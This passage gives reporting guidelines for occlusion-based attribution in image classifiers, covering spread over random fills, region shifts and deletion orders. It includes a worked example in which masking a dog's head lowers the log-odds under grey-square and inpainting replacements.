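7. Spread. Give the range or standard deviation over repeated samples of a random fill and over small shifts of the region.

If the report also includes an attribution map, it should give the deletion results for both orders of removal and for a random order.

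Suppose the feature is the head of the only dog in a photograph, and the log-odds for "dog" are 5.0. A grey square over the head lowers them to 2.9, a drop of 2.1, and shifting the square by a few pixels gives drops between 1.8 and 2.2. Replacing the head with ten different inpaintings gives a mean drop of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Grey squares over 19 background regions give drops between −0.2 and 0.5, and masking other photographs barely changes the class frequencies. The report should give both 2.1 and 1.5, state which replacement produced each, and mention that a grey square alone can account for a drop of up to about 0.5.
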